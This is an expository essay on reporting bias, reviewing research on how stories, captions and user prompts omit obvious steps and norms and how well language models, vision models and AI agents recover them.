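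Riedl acknowledged that stories leave out shared knowledge and gave the example of news reports about bank robberies, which omit what most robberies have in common. Like Gordon and Schubert, he suggested that a learner could infer the normal course of events from the obstacle a story describes. He also suggested using children's books about situations such as a visit to the doctor, and paying people to write typical stories.

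### Rewards in Pharmacy World

Riedl and Harrison's *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016) describes Quixote, a system that turns stories into rewards for a program that learns by trial and error. In the paper's example, a robot sent to fetch a prescription as quickly as possible would learn to rob the pharmacy unless it had guidance from stories, which would reward it for waiting in line and paying.

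Harrison and Riedl (2016), in *Towards Learning From Stories*, tested the idea in Pharmacy World, a small simulated world with a house, a bank, a doctor's office, a clinic and a pharmacy. A *plot graph* lists the events that can occur in an acceptable story, the order they must follow and which ones exclude each other. The program tracks which events have already happened and gets a reward for each new event that continues the story. Each reward is a base of 10 multiplied by the share of stories that include the event. The program loses 1 point in every other state.

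After 200,000 practice runs, the program went for a medical examination, withdrew money, bought the drugs and went home. If it failed to get a prescription, it bought weaker drugs instead. It did not steal, although stealing would have taken fewer actions.

The test shows that a program can follow a story it is given, but it is weak evidence that it can find norms in what people write. Harrison and Riedl built the plot graph by hand. It runs from leaving the house to returning home and does not include waiting in line. The simulation may not have needed a line, since the paper does not describe any other customers.

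The rewards also don't distinguish between the three reasons a story may leave something out. The program loses 1 point for a theft, and also for an ordinary movement across the room that doesn't advance the story. It would also lose 1 point for a courtesy that everyone observes without mentioning it. If a program took its rewards from the 100 pharmacy accounts above, it would earn 9 points for collecting medicine and 1.2 for waiting in line, but lose 1 for standing back from the counter. Harrison and Riedl reasoned that storytellers include important events more often, but this isn't true of events that storytellers consider too obvious to include.

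Riedl said that Quixote "simply prefers to not steal" after imitating the stories, in a comment quoted alongside the abstract of Riedl and Harrison. He did not claim that it had learned a rule against stealing. The difference would matter if the program could get the drugs only by stealing them. This never happens in Pharmacy World, because Harrison and Riedl included the weak drugs so that the program could always finish without stealing.

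*Learning From Stories* (Harrison and Riedl, 2016) used stories that online workers had written about a bank robbery. A program rewarded only for leaving with the money had the robber walk in, open the cash register and leave without dealing with anyone. Quixote instead rewarded events that occurred in the stories, so a program that followed them would rob the bank in a more typical way. The same method can teach a program to pay for drugs or to rob a bank. The program learns what people do in a certain kind of story, and whether that is also what they ought to do depends on which stories someone chose.

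Asking people for stories helps bring out these norms. Riedl said in Science Friday's *Storytelling Teaches Robots Right and Wrong* (2016) that people who write simple stories for the computer tend to describe what should happen, including standing in line and being polite. He gave no counts. His account fits Grice's maxim of quantity, but it does not show that the same norms appear in stories people tell each other. Quixote also discards sentences that do not resemble enough others, so, like the cleaning rules for DeScript and InScript, it could remove a courtesy that few writers mentioned.

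### Learning from terrible dinners

*Learning to predict script events from domain specific text* uses 143 restaurant stories from "Dinners from Hell." These stories are a better test of whether ordinary complaints reveal norms.

In one story, a family waits more than an hour for pizzas. Two waitresses go to check on the order and do not return. The manager finally explains that the pizzas burned, and the family tells him somebody should have said something earlier. He agrees and takes half off the bill. A reader could learn several norms from this: staff should keep customers informed, managers should take responsibility for mistakes, and customers who get bad service may get a discount. The discount also implies that the family would otherwise have paid the full bill. But the story does not mention that they stayed out of the kitchen and left other people's food alone while they waited.

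Students labeled every verb in the stories except forms of "to be" and similar linking verbs. Only 30.7% of the 8,202 verbs described events related to eating in a restaurant. The programs then had to predict an event removed from a story, using the other events involving the same person or thing. The best program ranked the missing event 272nd on average, compared with 298th for a simple method that ranked events by frequency. But it ranked the missing event in the top 50 only 43% of the time, compared with 50% for the simple method.

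These results support at most a modest claim about learning scripts from complaints. They support an even weaker claim about norms, because the programs learned which events occur together, not which ones somebody considered wrong. A program could learn that customers wait, call the waitress and then ask for the manager, without learning that the restaurant had let them down. The test also used only events the writers had mentioned, so it could not reveal what every writer had left out. The researchers left open whether the many violations affected the script the programs learned.

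### Collections of stated norms

Other researchers have asked people to state norms directly. Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020), in *Social Chemistry 101*, gave online workers 104,000 one-sentence situations and asked for the *rules of thumb* that each one brought to mind. The workers wrote 292,000 rules, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am."

About 71% of the situations came from places where people discuss things that have gone wrong or might be wrong: two Reddit forums, one for confessions and one where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and the Dear Abby advice column. Typical situations include banning an ex from a Spotify account and not wanting to do chores. The remaining 30,000 or so situations were sentences from a collection of short everyday stories.

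The rules are less limited to disputes than these sources suggest. Forbes and colleagues asked workers to explain the basics, as they would to a five-year-old. For "Punching a friend who stole from me", workers wrote rules including that injuring people is unacceptable and that people should not steal. Hardly anyone disputes either rule, and someone telling this story would have no reason to state them. So readers of a story about a breach can supply uncontested norms if someone asks them for the rules behind it.

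For *NormBank*, Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) gave workers a behaviour and a place, such as spitting at a dentist's office, and asked when the behaviour would be expected, okay or unexpected. A dentist should not spit there, and neither should a patient who is still checking in. The researchers chose this approach because it produces situations that people would not mention in ordinary dialogue. *NormBank* contains 155,000 norms for 129 settings.

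This method can identify norms that nobody breaks, but only if someone thinks of the behaviour. Ziems and colleagues used the language model GPT-3 to generate behaviours, and prompted it specifically for unexpected ones. The resulting list goes beyond behaviours that people complain about, but it is still limited to what a model trained on text can generate.

Its labels also mix norms with habits. An "expected" behaviour is one that duty requires or that people consider very likely, and an "unexpected" one may be forbidden or just very unlikely. Standing back from the pharmacy counter and shifting from foot to foot could both count as expected. *Social Chemistry 101* handles this better, with separate labels for whether an action is good or bad, how much social pressure people feel and whether it is legal.

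Agreement on the NormBank entries was limited. Other workers judged 82.5% of them sensible and 72.9% normative, but fully endorsed only about half by majority vote. Ziems and colleagues traced some disagreements to differences in what the workers knew. One worker, apparently familiar with the Cambodian tradition, considered it normal to honour ancestors at the Cambodian New Year, while another marked it as unexpected. A norm that is obvious to one group may be unknown to another, so people asked for obvious norms will not always give the same answers.

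### Do accounts of breaches recover the rarest ones?

Suppose that a million people write about a visit to the pharmacy. With the usual relation between frequency and mention rate, and more invented figures, their accounts would contain these mentions of breaches:

| Norm | How often a visit includes a breach | Share of those visits in which the writer mentions it | Expected mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
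| Wait your turn | 1 in 100 | 20% | 2,000 |
| Don't take another customer's medicine | 1 in 100,000 | 80% | 8 |
| Don't lick the counter | 1 in 100 million | 100% | 0.01 |

Writers are five times as likely to mention seeing someone lick the counter as seeing someone push in, but they see counter-licking a million times less often. A mention rate cannot exceed 100%, so it cannot make up for extreme rarity. Retelling may partly make up for this rarity, since one strange incident can produce thousands of posts, as a single plane crash does. But someone first has to break the norm in front of a person who cares enough to write about it.

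This method sometimes recovers norms that people agree on. On the Milan metro, a woman wearing a false belly to look pregnant boarded crowded cars. Nautilus, in *Seeing a superhero on the subway makes people more likely to surrender their seats*, reports that 38% of passengers offered her a seat in ordinary conditions, and over 67% did when a man dressed as Batman was also in the car. Many people who fail to give up a seat would probably agree that they should, so such a norm can produce plenty of complaints without being controversial. Accounts of breaches tend to miss the norms that people both accept and almost always follow.

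Children break many norms that adults follow. Toddlers lick pharmacy counters, for example, and their parents then have to tell them not to. *Social stories* are short texts that guide children through particular situations. Vanderbilt University's *Social Stories for Young Children* describes them as covering social rules and the scripts of unfamiliar activities. But these texts also tend to follow breaches. According to Michigan State University's *Once upon a social story*, people often write them when a child is struggling with a behaviour such as hitting. They are therefore more likely to help with norms that children find difficult than with those that only arise for adults, such as not listening while a stranger discusses a prescription.

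Defenders of stories also reply that a learner does not need an account of every possible breach. The rule "People should not steal from others" covers taking medicine from behind the counter, even if nobody has ever written about it. This reply works well for theft and injury, where a general rule is enough in most cases. It works less well for norms that depend on details of the situation. In an example from Ziems and colleagues, waiters may drink soda, and people may usually drink it while they work, but a waiter should not drink it while serving. A learner that combined the first two rules would get this wrong. Similarly, a general rule about respecting privacy does not specify how far to stand from the pharmacy counter.

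To test this directly, researchers would first list norms by watching people rather than reading what they write. Other people would rate how often they see each norm broken, and the researchers would then look for each norm in complaints, advice columns and children's books. If norms are left out of text because people rarely break them, the researchers should find a smaller share of the norms that are broken less often, though the drop should be less steep for norms that small children break. Neither Forbes and colleagues nor Ziems and colleagues ran this test.

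## Do models trained on text and captions inherit the gap?

A language model learns by predicting the words in a large collection of text. The better it gets at this, the more closely its predictions match what people write, which may differ greatly from what usually happens. The invented restaurant accounts described earlier contain 19.6 mentions of paying and 16 of leaving without paying. If a model trained perfectly on only these accounts had to choose between the two endings, it would give paying a probability of 19.6/35.6, or 55%, although the true figure is 98%. Training on more accounts of the same kind would only bring the model closer to 55%.

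Real training text is more varied. It includes etiquette guides, menus with prices, arguments about splitting the bill and sentences such as "I forgot my wallet". A model might infer from these that diners normally pay, even though few people write that they paid.

Results also depend on the test, because a model can state an obvious fact when asked and still fail to act on it unprompted. A model that correctly answers that diners pay may still write a restaurant story that leaves out payment. That isn't necessarily a mistake, since a human writer would probably leave it out too. It would be worse if an AI agent sent a user to a restaurant without checking whether it was open that day.

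### Early tests of actions and outcomes

In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, Shwartz and Choi (2020) used three language models, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, to repeat Gordon and Van Durme's comparison of murder and breathing. They used US statistics to estimate how many times various things happen to a person in a lifetime. They had the models complete sentences such as "The person is ___" and compared the scores for each verb with these estimates.

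Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they become more different. Plain counts from web text had a divergence of 2.94 from the real frequencies. RoBERTa's was 3.08, and BERT and GPT-2 both had 3.77, so all three models did worse than the counts. The models gave better estimates than the counts for some common but rarely mentioned actions, such as blinking and eating, but worse ones for breathing and thinking. They also exaggerated rare events such as dying more than the web text did. BERT's top completions of "The person is ___" were "killed" (7.5%), "married" (6.6%) and "dying" (4.2%).

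This test was harsh because people mostly write "The person is breathing" when there is some doubt about it, so a model that gives the sentence a low probability is predicting text correctly. Shwartz and Choi acknowledged that the scores don't represent frequencies, although researchers often treat them as a measure of plausibility. Their result is a good reason not to use the scores that way, but it doesn't show what a model would answer if asked whether breathing is more common than murder.

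They also tested whether models could predict ordinary outcomes. Given "The man turned on the faucet", one model continued with water running in a steady stream. The largest GPT-2 continued with the man's blood spraying everywhere, but with a different method for choosing words it produced water gushing out of the sink. On a test with two possible causes or effects for each event, five models scored between 43% and 61%. Always choosing the answer position that was more often correct would have scored 55%.

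Shwartz and Choi then tried to use disconfirmed expectations, the "but it didn't break" sentences from which Gordon and Schubert had learned rules. If a model rates "Yet, somehow she did not lose her appetite" as plausible after a girl finds a bug in her cereal, it should infer that people in her position usually lose their appetite. Adding such sentences usually made the models less accurate. One model rated it plausible that a cook had run out of onions and yet, for some reason, his eyes did not water. The model had connected onions with watering eyes but ignored the "not".

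### Typical colours and larger models

Colour makes a cleaner test because researchers can ask people what colour an object usually is. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) had online workers rate how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of 11 colours. They also counted colour words in Google Books, where "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana".

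Their counts supply some of the evidence that the study of parents' adjectives lacked. Writers put a colour word before an object's name 5.6% of the time for objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, 9.7% for objects with a few typical colours, such as apples, and 20.3% for objects that can be almost any colour, such as cars. People name a colour less often when the reader can guess it. But these counts compare different kinds of object, so they don't show whether writers mention the colour of a purple carrot more often than that of an orange one.

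Paik and colleagues then had language models complete sentences such as "Most bananas are ___". For objects with one typical colour, the models' answers correlated more closely with the book counts (63 on average) than with people's ratings (40), where 100 is a perfect correlation. The best model chose the most typical colour for 42.9% of these objects, about the same as the book counts (43.9%). Paik and colleagues concluded that training on text alone limits how well a model can understand language.

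Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models*, extended the test to shape, material, size and which objects appear together. They found that larger models did no better and suggested the solution lay in the data. But the models in both studies were small by later standards, mostly with a few hundred million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

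In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) tested much larger models on the same 521 objects. The table shows how often each model, after seeing five examples, chose the right colour for objects with one typical colour. The GPT-3 model sizes are estimates.

| Source of the answer | Parameters | Correct colour |
|---|---|---|
| Google Books counts | – | 43.9% |
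| GPT-3 Ada | 350 million | 19.7% |
| GPT-3 Babbage | 1.3 billion | 32.3% |
| GPT-3 Curie | 6.7 billion | 53.5% |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 175 billion | 82.3% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 53.0% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 73.2% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 80.8% |

Across all 521 objects, the smallest PaLM model's answers correlated more strongly with the book counts (62) than with people's ratings (53), while the largest PaLM's answers correlated more strongly with the ratings (66) than with the counts (60). The larger models were therefore not just copying the counts more accurately. When Liu and colleagues examined ten of the largest PaLM's errors on objects with one typical colour, they found only one clear mistake, a red picnic basket.

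Without the examples in the prompt, the largest PaLM chose the right colour only 53.0% of the time, compared with 80.8% with them. It had evidently learned many of the colours but didn't reliably produce them until the examples showed what kind of answer was required.

It is less clear how the larger models learned the colours. They may have inferred them from indirect evidence or remembered the few passages that state them. Liu and colleagues acknowledged that larger models might be better at remembering long passages, which are missed by counts of two- and three-word phrases. They also suggested that models may learn what "most" implies about a colour. To use invented figures, if a collection of text mentions bananas 10 million times and one mention in 1,000 says that they are normally yellow, it contains 10,000 such statements, and a large model may need far fewer to learn the colour.

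The same could be true of steps in scripts. None of the 86 InScript stories about flying mentioned unfastening a seat belt, but airline safety instructions explain how to do it. A model trained on enough kinds of text can learn a step that storytellers never mention. The colour tests don't show whether a model could learn a step that no text states.

### Impossible events and unlikely ones

A system that learns scripts has to distinguish what usually happens from what could happen. For example, diners can leave a restaurant without paying, but few do.

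Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, tested this distinction with pairs of sentences. In one group, swapping the participants usually made the event impossible, as in "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". In another, both participants were people and the swap made the event unlikely, as in "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". A model got a pair right if it gave the more plausible sentence a higher probability.

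On the first group, five models scored between 93% and 98%, compared with 100% for people's average ratings. On the second, they scored between 74% and 84%, compared with 95% for people. Larger models did better on the second group, but even the largest, a 30-billion-parameter model added in a later revision of the study, fell well short of people.

Reporting bias could help explain this pattern. People almost never write that a laptop bought a teacher, so text is a fairly good guide to which events are possible. A boy who tutors his nanny makes a better story than a nanny who tutors a boy, so text may contain too many unlikely events of this kind. But the experiment can't confirm this explanation, because people also found it harder to tell the unlikely events from the likely ones. The average difference in plausibility within a pair, out of a maximum of 1, was 0.78 for possible and impossible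 events and 0.38 for likely and unlikely ones. Kauf and colleagues found that word choice and the difference between people and objects did not fully explain the gap.

They deliberately left out models that had been trained further, for example on human feedback. Their figures therefore show what models learn from predicting words, not how well today's AI assistants would judge the same events.

### Captions and the limits of scale

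A model trained on images as well as text could learn from the images what writers leave out. A photograph shows that a banana is yellow even if its caption doesn't mention the colour. Paik and colleagues found some support for this with CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. They trained small networks to predict colours from the internal representations of different models and tested them on new objects. The predictions based on CLIP had an average correlation of 0.64 with people's ratings, compared with 0.55 for the best text-only model.

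But captions have gaps too. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) argued in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* that people writing captions rarely mention position, number, absence, or what happens before and after the moment shown. Someone posting a photograph is more likely to write "at the game today!" than to mention that it shows 37 people.

To test this, they searched several collections of captions for relevant words. One of these, LAION-2B, has about two billion images and their descriptions from websites. They checked samples of the matches by hand, since "under" can also refer to a price, as in "jeans under $25". They then gave multiple-choice or counting questions about images to a range of models, including OpenCLIP, a family of models trained on LAION.

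| Type of question | Estimated share of LAION captions with this information | Score from guessing | Best OpenCLIP model | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.1% | 25% | 30.6% | 98.5% |
| Before or after | 0.2% | 50% | 59.0% | 97.0% |
| Number | 1.7% | 11.1% | 64.1% | 92.3% |
| Negation | 0.1% | 25% | 15.5% | 64.7% |

OpenCLIP did worse than guessing on negation because it ignored the word "not". Asked to choose a true description from several of the form "a photo of a cup that is not red", it tended to choose one that named a colour the cup had.

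Kamath and colleagues also compared 32 OpenCLIP models that differed in size and amount of training data. Greater scale did not help with questions about position or the order of events, and helped only very slightly with negation. It did help with counting, but they estimate that matching people would take several orders of magnitude more computing power.

The 0.1% figure for position covers only four phrases ("on top of", "under", "left of" and "right of"), so it excludes captions that use "next to" or "behind". In two billion captions, 0.1% is still about two million examples, though far more captions (3.2%) contain "black".

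CLIP's training task may therefore be part of the problem. The model only has to pick out the right caption from a batch, and if just one caption mentions a cat and a dog, it can do so without distinguishing which animal is on the left. Kamath and colleagues noted this themselves. More captions of the same kind would not require the model to learn "left of", so their scaling test can't separate the effect of what people leave out from the effect of the training task.

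The study's title claims more than its results support. The best closed models, whose developers do not disclose their training data, came close to the human score of 100% on position and on before and after. These were 2024 models, which newer ones have since replaced. Negation was the exception, with a top score of 64.7%. Scale also helped in the open LLaVA-1.5 family, which scored 37.6% on position with 7 billion parameters and 61.7% with 13 billion.

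However, size alone doesn't explain the high scores, since Qwen2-VL scored 98.3% on position with only 7 billion parameters. Its developers may have used captions that describe positions, computer-generated scenes with known layouts, data that marks where each object is, or a better training method. The model may also have seen some of the test images before. Kamath and colleagues favoured deliberate data collection, and they found that people do include details such as position when the instructions ask for them. But without access to the training data, nobody can tell whether the closed models inferred what captions leave out or learned it from people paid to write it down.

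### Simple questions in late 2026

The strongest current models answer most simple, explicit questions correctly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try.

They were less consistent. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and a strict version of the test requires a model to answer every variant correctly four times, for 16 correct answers per group. The five best models did this for an average of 86% of the groups, and the overall winner, GPT-6.2 Astra, did it for 92%.

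About 73% of all wrong answers came from misreading an image. The two largest causes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). Kamath and colleagues found that captions rarely include spatial information or counts, so current models may still have a weakness that began with their training data. The match is only suggestive, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one earlier model had failed, and many of the errors involved partly hidden objects, which would be hard to see whatever the training captions contained.

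Another type of error is more clearly linked to what people write. In 8% of wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or solved the familiar version of a puzzle, even though the question had changed a key detail. Evidently, a model can answer the version of a riddle that appears on thousands of websites instead of the one it was given.

The exam is of little use for studying scripts. Only four of its 136 groups test common sense and basic physics, and three test implied meaning. Each question also specifies exactly what the model has to answer, so a model could score 100% on questions about whether shops close on public holidays and still send someone to a closed shop on New Year's Day.

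### Requirements that users leave unstated

People asking an AI system for help leave out much of what they would leave out when asking a friend. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, studied developers who write standing instructions for such systems. In one of their examples, the instructions for a travel adviser don't mention visas or bad weather, perhaps because the developer assumes that any competent adviser would warn a customer about both.

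They collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks: giving travel advice, explaining computer code and writing product descriptions. They then wrote prompts that each stated half of a task's requirements, and measured how well three models met the stated and unstated ones. Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when a requirement was unstated. But in 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time.

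The models did best on requirements about format, such as starting with a summary, and reached the 98% level in 70.7% of those cases. They reached it in 22.9% of cases for requirements that depend on the situation, such as warning about the weather. Many background conditions also depend on the situation. For instance, a traveller needs to get a visa only if her destination requires one for her passport and she doesn't already have it.

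Unstated requirements were also less stable. After model updates, accuracy fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. One update to GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to write skimmable answers without being instructed to.

Not all of these requirements were obvious. Yang and colleagues kept any requirement that at least one of three annotators considered important, so a model that missed one may have made a reasonable choice. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025. The figures are better evidence of a difference between stated and unstated requirements than of how often current models miss something everyone would expect.

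Newer tests evaluate agents, which take actions instead of only writing answers. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 scenarios in simulated worlds. The requests looked simple, but a correct solution had to account for something the user had not mentioned, such as another person's privacy, someone's accessibility needs or the risk of a disaster. The agent could discover these constraints by exploring the world. The best model passed 48.3% of the scenarios.

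This is closer to the problem of unstated norms and background conditions than any test of colours or captions is. The striking contrast with the scores of 96% to 98% on *Humanity's First Exam* doesn't measure the gap between knowing and acting, because the tests use different models and tasks, and some of the agents' failures may have come from poor planning. A direct comparison would require asking each model about a constraint and separately giving it a task in which the constraint matters but isn't mentioned.

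Stating a requirement doesn't always solve the problem, either. In *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (2026), a message setting out what a good reply needs reduced the failure rate across eight models from 52% to 43%. Most failures remained, so unstated requirements can't have been their only cause. Telling the agents about their reader had no significant effect, so this information did not lead them to work out what the reader needed.

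An agent can also ask. *τ-Rec-Books* (2026) tested this with agents that recommend books to simulated users. The table shows how reliably the agents met the users' requirements. A task counts as a success only if the agent completed it all four times.

| How users revealed their requirements | Average reliability |
|---|---|
| Volunteered them | 95.5% |
| Volunteered some and gave others only if asked | 58.2% |
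| Kept some hidden even when asked | 9.9% |

In the second group, agents that found out everything they could by asking succeeded in 98% of attempts. The others still succeeded in 52%, partly because popular books often met the requirements. Most of the failures came from agents that asked no questions or missed a topic. The hidden requirements were harder because the agent had to suggest books and learn from the user's reactions. Agents often skipped this step and recommended a book they had never tried out on the user.

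However, users also leave out preferences that an agent can't infer from common knowledge, such as a dislike of long novels. They leave out the need for an open shop because anyone can infer it. A good agent should act on that need without asking, but it has to ask about a user's taste in books. An agent that treated both alike would either annoy its users with obvious questions or guess at their preferences.

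Agents also miss some kinds of unstated requirements more often than others. In *ReqElicitGym* (2026), models interviewed simulated users about what they wanted from a piece of software. The models uncovered a moderate share of the unstated requirements about content and about how users would interact with the program, but almost every model uncovered less than 1% of those about visual style.

*AURA* (2026) tried to make this kind of search more deliberate. Before an agent acts, the system estimates the gap between the user's literal question and what she probably needs, then uses that estimate to decide how much to investigate. On 100 questions in four simulated settings, this increased the share of implicit needs covered by the agent by about seven percentage points. The gain was statistically reliable in three of the four settings.

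## Ways of getting people to state the missing steps

People leave steps out for different reasons, so a method that recovers one missing step may not recover another. The table pairs each reason with the methods that seem most likely to help.

| Why the speaker leaves something out | What may recover it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The listener can infer it | Asking for it by name, or requiring an account for a reader who can't infer anything | Paying for a meal |
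| It is too trivial to tell | Asking about that detail, or watching | Moving the salt |
| The speaker does it without noticing | A detailed interview, ideally with a recording | How hard a surgeon pushes |
| The speaker describes larger steps | Asking what a step consists of, or requiring small fixed actions | Sitting down to watch television |
| Nobody considers doing otherwise | Watching, or examining how people have left things | Standing back from a pharmacy counter |

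Asking for a story fit for a child and pooling many people's lists both recover some steps, but not the ones that everybody omits.

### Asking for a kind of detail by name

Kamath and colleagues, who found that captions rarely mention position, number, absence or time, also tested whether different instructions would change this. They picked 100 photographs at random from COCO, a collection of captioned everyday images, and had online workers caption them under each of four sets of instructions. Three sets came from existing projects, and the researchers wrote the fourth, which asked for all four kinds of detail.

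Captions had to contain at least eight words and could be as long as the writer liked. People who took longer than expected received a bonus, but they learned of it only afterwards, so they had the usual reason to be brief while writing. The table shows the share of captions that contained each kind of detail.

| Source of the instructions | Position | Number | Negation | Before or after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
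| COCO (requests none of these) | 8% | 23% | 2% | 2% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (requests position and number) | 17% | 38% | 3% | 0% |
| PixMo (requests position and number) | 21% | 43% | 12% | 1% |
| Kamath and colleagues (requests all four) | 14% | 39% | 52% | 44% |

The increases in negation and time are far too large to be due to chance. The COCO instructions prohibited describing what might have happened in the past or future, which could explain their 2% rate for time. But the rate was no higher with the LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo instructions. Kamath and colleagues argued that if these details were just hard to put into words, new instructions would not have helped. People could evidently see what was missing from a picture, or guess what would happen next, and only needed a reason to mention it.

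They also concluded that asking for one kind of detail does not bring out another. That holds for time but less well for negation, which rose to 12% under the PixMo instructions although these did not request it. Asking for a detail explicitly doesn't guarantee that people will include it, either. When the instructions requested all four kinds, nearly half of the captions contained no negation and only 14% mentioned position. Position appeared in 8% of captions when the instructions requested none of the four, and with 100 captions in each group this difference could be chance.

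Requiring longer captions recovered only some of the missing information. For 50 of the photographs, Kamath and colleagues used the COCO instructions again but required at least 50 words. Position appeared in 20% of these captions and number in 50%, about twice the earlier rates, while negation and time did not appear at all. This was not a fair test for time, because the instructions still discouraged mentioning it, but they did not discourage negation. People asked to write more apparently add more of what they already tend to mention.

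People asked to write down what is absent from a scene have countless things to choose from, since a photograph of a dog and a cat also contains no parrots or lamps. They will probably choose something that somebody might have wondered about. Similarly, people asked what customers don't do in a pharmacy might mention jumping the queue long before they thought of lying on the floor.

Instructions can also produce descriptions that include the requested details but are inaccurate. The language model GPT-4 wrote many of the descriptions used to train LLaVA-1.5, under instructions to include positions and counts. Kamath and colleagues found that GPT-4 often got these wrong, for example by placing an object to the left of something when it was on the right.

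Kamath and colleagues could not afford to collect enough captions this way to train a model, so they ran a smaller experiment with existing data to test whether a model would learn more from such captions. They trained the larger LLaVA-1.5 model further on about 26,000 examples, including 9,000 from TallyQA, a collection of counting questions. As a result, 39% of the examples involved counting, the same share as in the captions written under their instructions. The model's score on a counting test rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. Further training on the same amount of the model's ordinary training data, 6.9% of which involved counting, raised the score to only 50.7%.

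The two results differ by 3.7 percentage points, or about 19 of the 507 questions. People scored 100%. The experiment suggests that more counting data helps a little with counting. It is weaker evidence for the instructions, because the model was not trained on the captions people wrote when following them. The TallyQA examples were evenly spread over the numbers from two to ten, but most of the counts in the captions were of two things, so a model trained on those captions might learn to recognize pairs rather than to count.

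### Writing for a robot

Researchers can ask people to write for a reader that can't infer anything, instead of naming the details they want. *VirtualHome* (Puig, Ra and colleagues, 2018) collected household activities as programs that a simulated robot could carry out. Online workers first thought of an activity that might start in a given room, such as making coffee, and described it in detail. Other workers then turned the descriptions into programs by joining blocks in an interface adapted from one that teaches children to code. Each block was a small action with its objects, such as walking to the sofa. The researchers told these workers that the program would drive a robot and had to include every step, even those the description left out.

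Puig and colleagues describe watching television the way a person might describe it to a friend: "Switch on the television, and watch it from the sofa." They also give a five-line program for the activity.

| Line of the program | Is it in the description? |
|---|---|
| Walk to the television | No |
| Switch on the television | Yes |
| Walk to the sofa | No |
| Sit on the sofa | Only implied, by "from the sofa" |
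| Watch the television | Yes |

Each object in the program also has a number, which shows that the television the person switches on is the one she later watches. A friend would assume this, but a robot in a house with two televisions could choose the wrong one.

Puig and colleagues point out that the description omits picking up the remote control and sitting down. Their program includes sitting down but not the remote control. This may be deliberate, since somebody who has walked to the television can press a button on it. But if the television responds only to the remote, the program would fail at the second line. The program also assumes that the television has power and that nobody else is watching it. A program of this kind cannot include either assumption because it is only a sequence of actions, with no place for conditions or prohibitions.

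The descriptions averaged 21.9 words in 3.2 sentences, and the programs averaged 11.6 steps. These averages can't be used to calculate the share of steps that people mentioned, because one sentence may contain several steps. They also don't show how much of the extra detail came from imagining a robot and how much came from the blocks, which forced people to describe activities in small actions.

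The programs had gaps even though the workers who wrote them had been told to include every step and more qualified workers had checked them. Puig and colleagues asked five workers to rate each of 100 programs. According to the ratings, 64% of the programs were complete, 28% were missing minor steps and 8% were missing crucial ones. The paper gives walking to a chair before sitting in it as an example of a minor step, and filling a glass before drinking from it as an example of a crucial one. The true share of complete programs may be lower than 64%, because a rater who takes a step for granted will not notice that it is missing.

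The researchers also based the 77 available blocks on verbs that were common in the ordinary descriptions, so an action that nobody had mentioned was unlikely to have a block. Workers could write a missing action in their own words, but Puig and colleagues removed the 446 programs that relied on this, about a quarter of the first 1,703. They also used these entries to find blocks they needed to add.

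Running a program could expose a gap that no rater had noticed. If a simulator does not allow drinking from an empty glass, a program that omits filling the glass will fail. But a simulator can also hide gaps. When a program referred to an object that a simulated home did not contain, the VirtualHome software added one before starting. A program for making coffee would therefore never fail for lack of coffee, even though having coffee in the house is the kind of background condition that people leave unstated.

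### Interviewing people about what they do automatically

A person who performs a step without noticing may leave it out however simple-minded the reader. Researchers who design training for surgeons, nurses and other specialists have tried to solve this problem with *cognitive task analysis*, which Brown, Power and Gore, in *Cognitive Task Analysis*, describe as a set of semi-structured interview techniques. The interviewer has a fixed list of topics but can follow up on any answer. A common version works like this:

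1. The expert lists the main parts of the task in order.
2. For each part, the interviewer asks what the expert does, what decisions she makes, what the alternatives are and how she chooses between them.
3. The interviewer also asks what must happen before that part can start, what equipment it needs, what the expert has to see, hear or feel, and what counts as doing it well.
4. The interviewer writes up the answers, and the expert corrects them.
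5. Other experts go through the same interview and check each other's versions, until they can all approve a single description.

These questions can be used outside surgery too. Suppose a passenger says she got off the bus at her stop. An interviewer could ask how she knew it was her stop, when she decided to ring the bell, and what she would have done if someone had been standing in front of the door. Her answers might supply a landmark, a judgement about timing and the norm of saying "excuse me". The interviewer would not need to think of any of these beforehand.

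Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, used such interviews to find out what surgeons omit when they teach. They filmed three surgeons, all with a reputation as outstanding teachers, performing a colonoscopy (an examination of the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube) in front of trainees who were new to it. They asked the surgeons to think aloud and describe the steps and decisions as thoroughly as possible. An interviewer later watched the videos and questioned the surgeons about their decisions. The researchers used the interviews to make one checklist of 26 essential steps and another of decisions, then compared both with what the surgeons had said while teaching.

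| Surgeon | Steps mentioned | Steps with an explanation of how to do them | Decisions mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

Some of these gaps may not be real omissions. The checklist includes removing polyps, which applies only to patients who have them, and a step marked as optional. It also includes obtaining the patient's consent, which is a norm, and checking that the equipment works, which is a background condition. Their inclusion is encouraging for anyone who wants to recover more than movements, but both are standard in medical training, and experienced surgeons are unlikely to have forgotten them.

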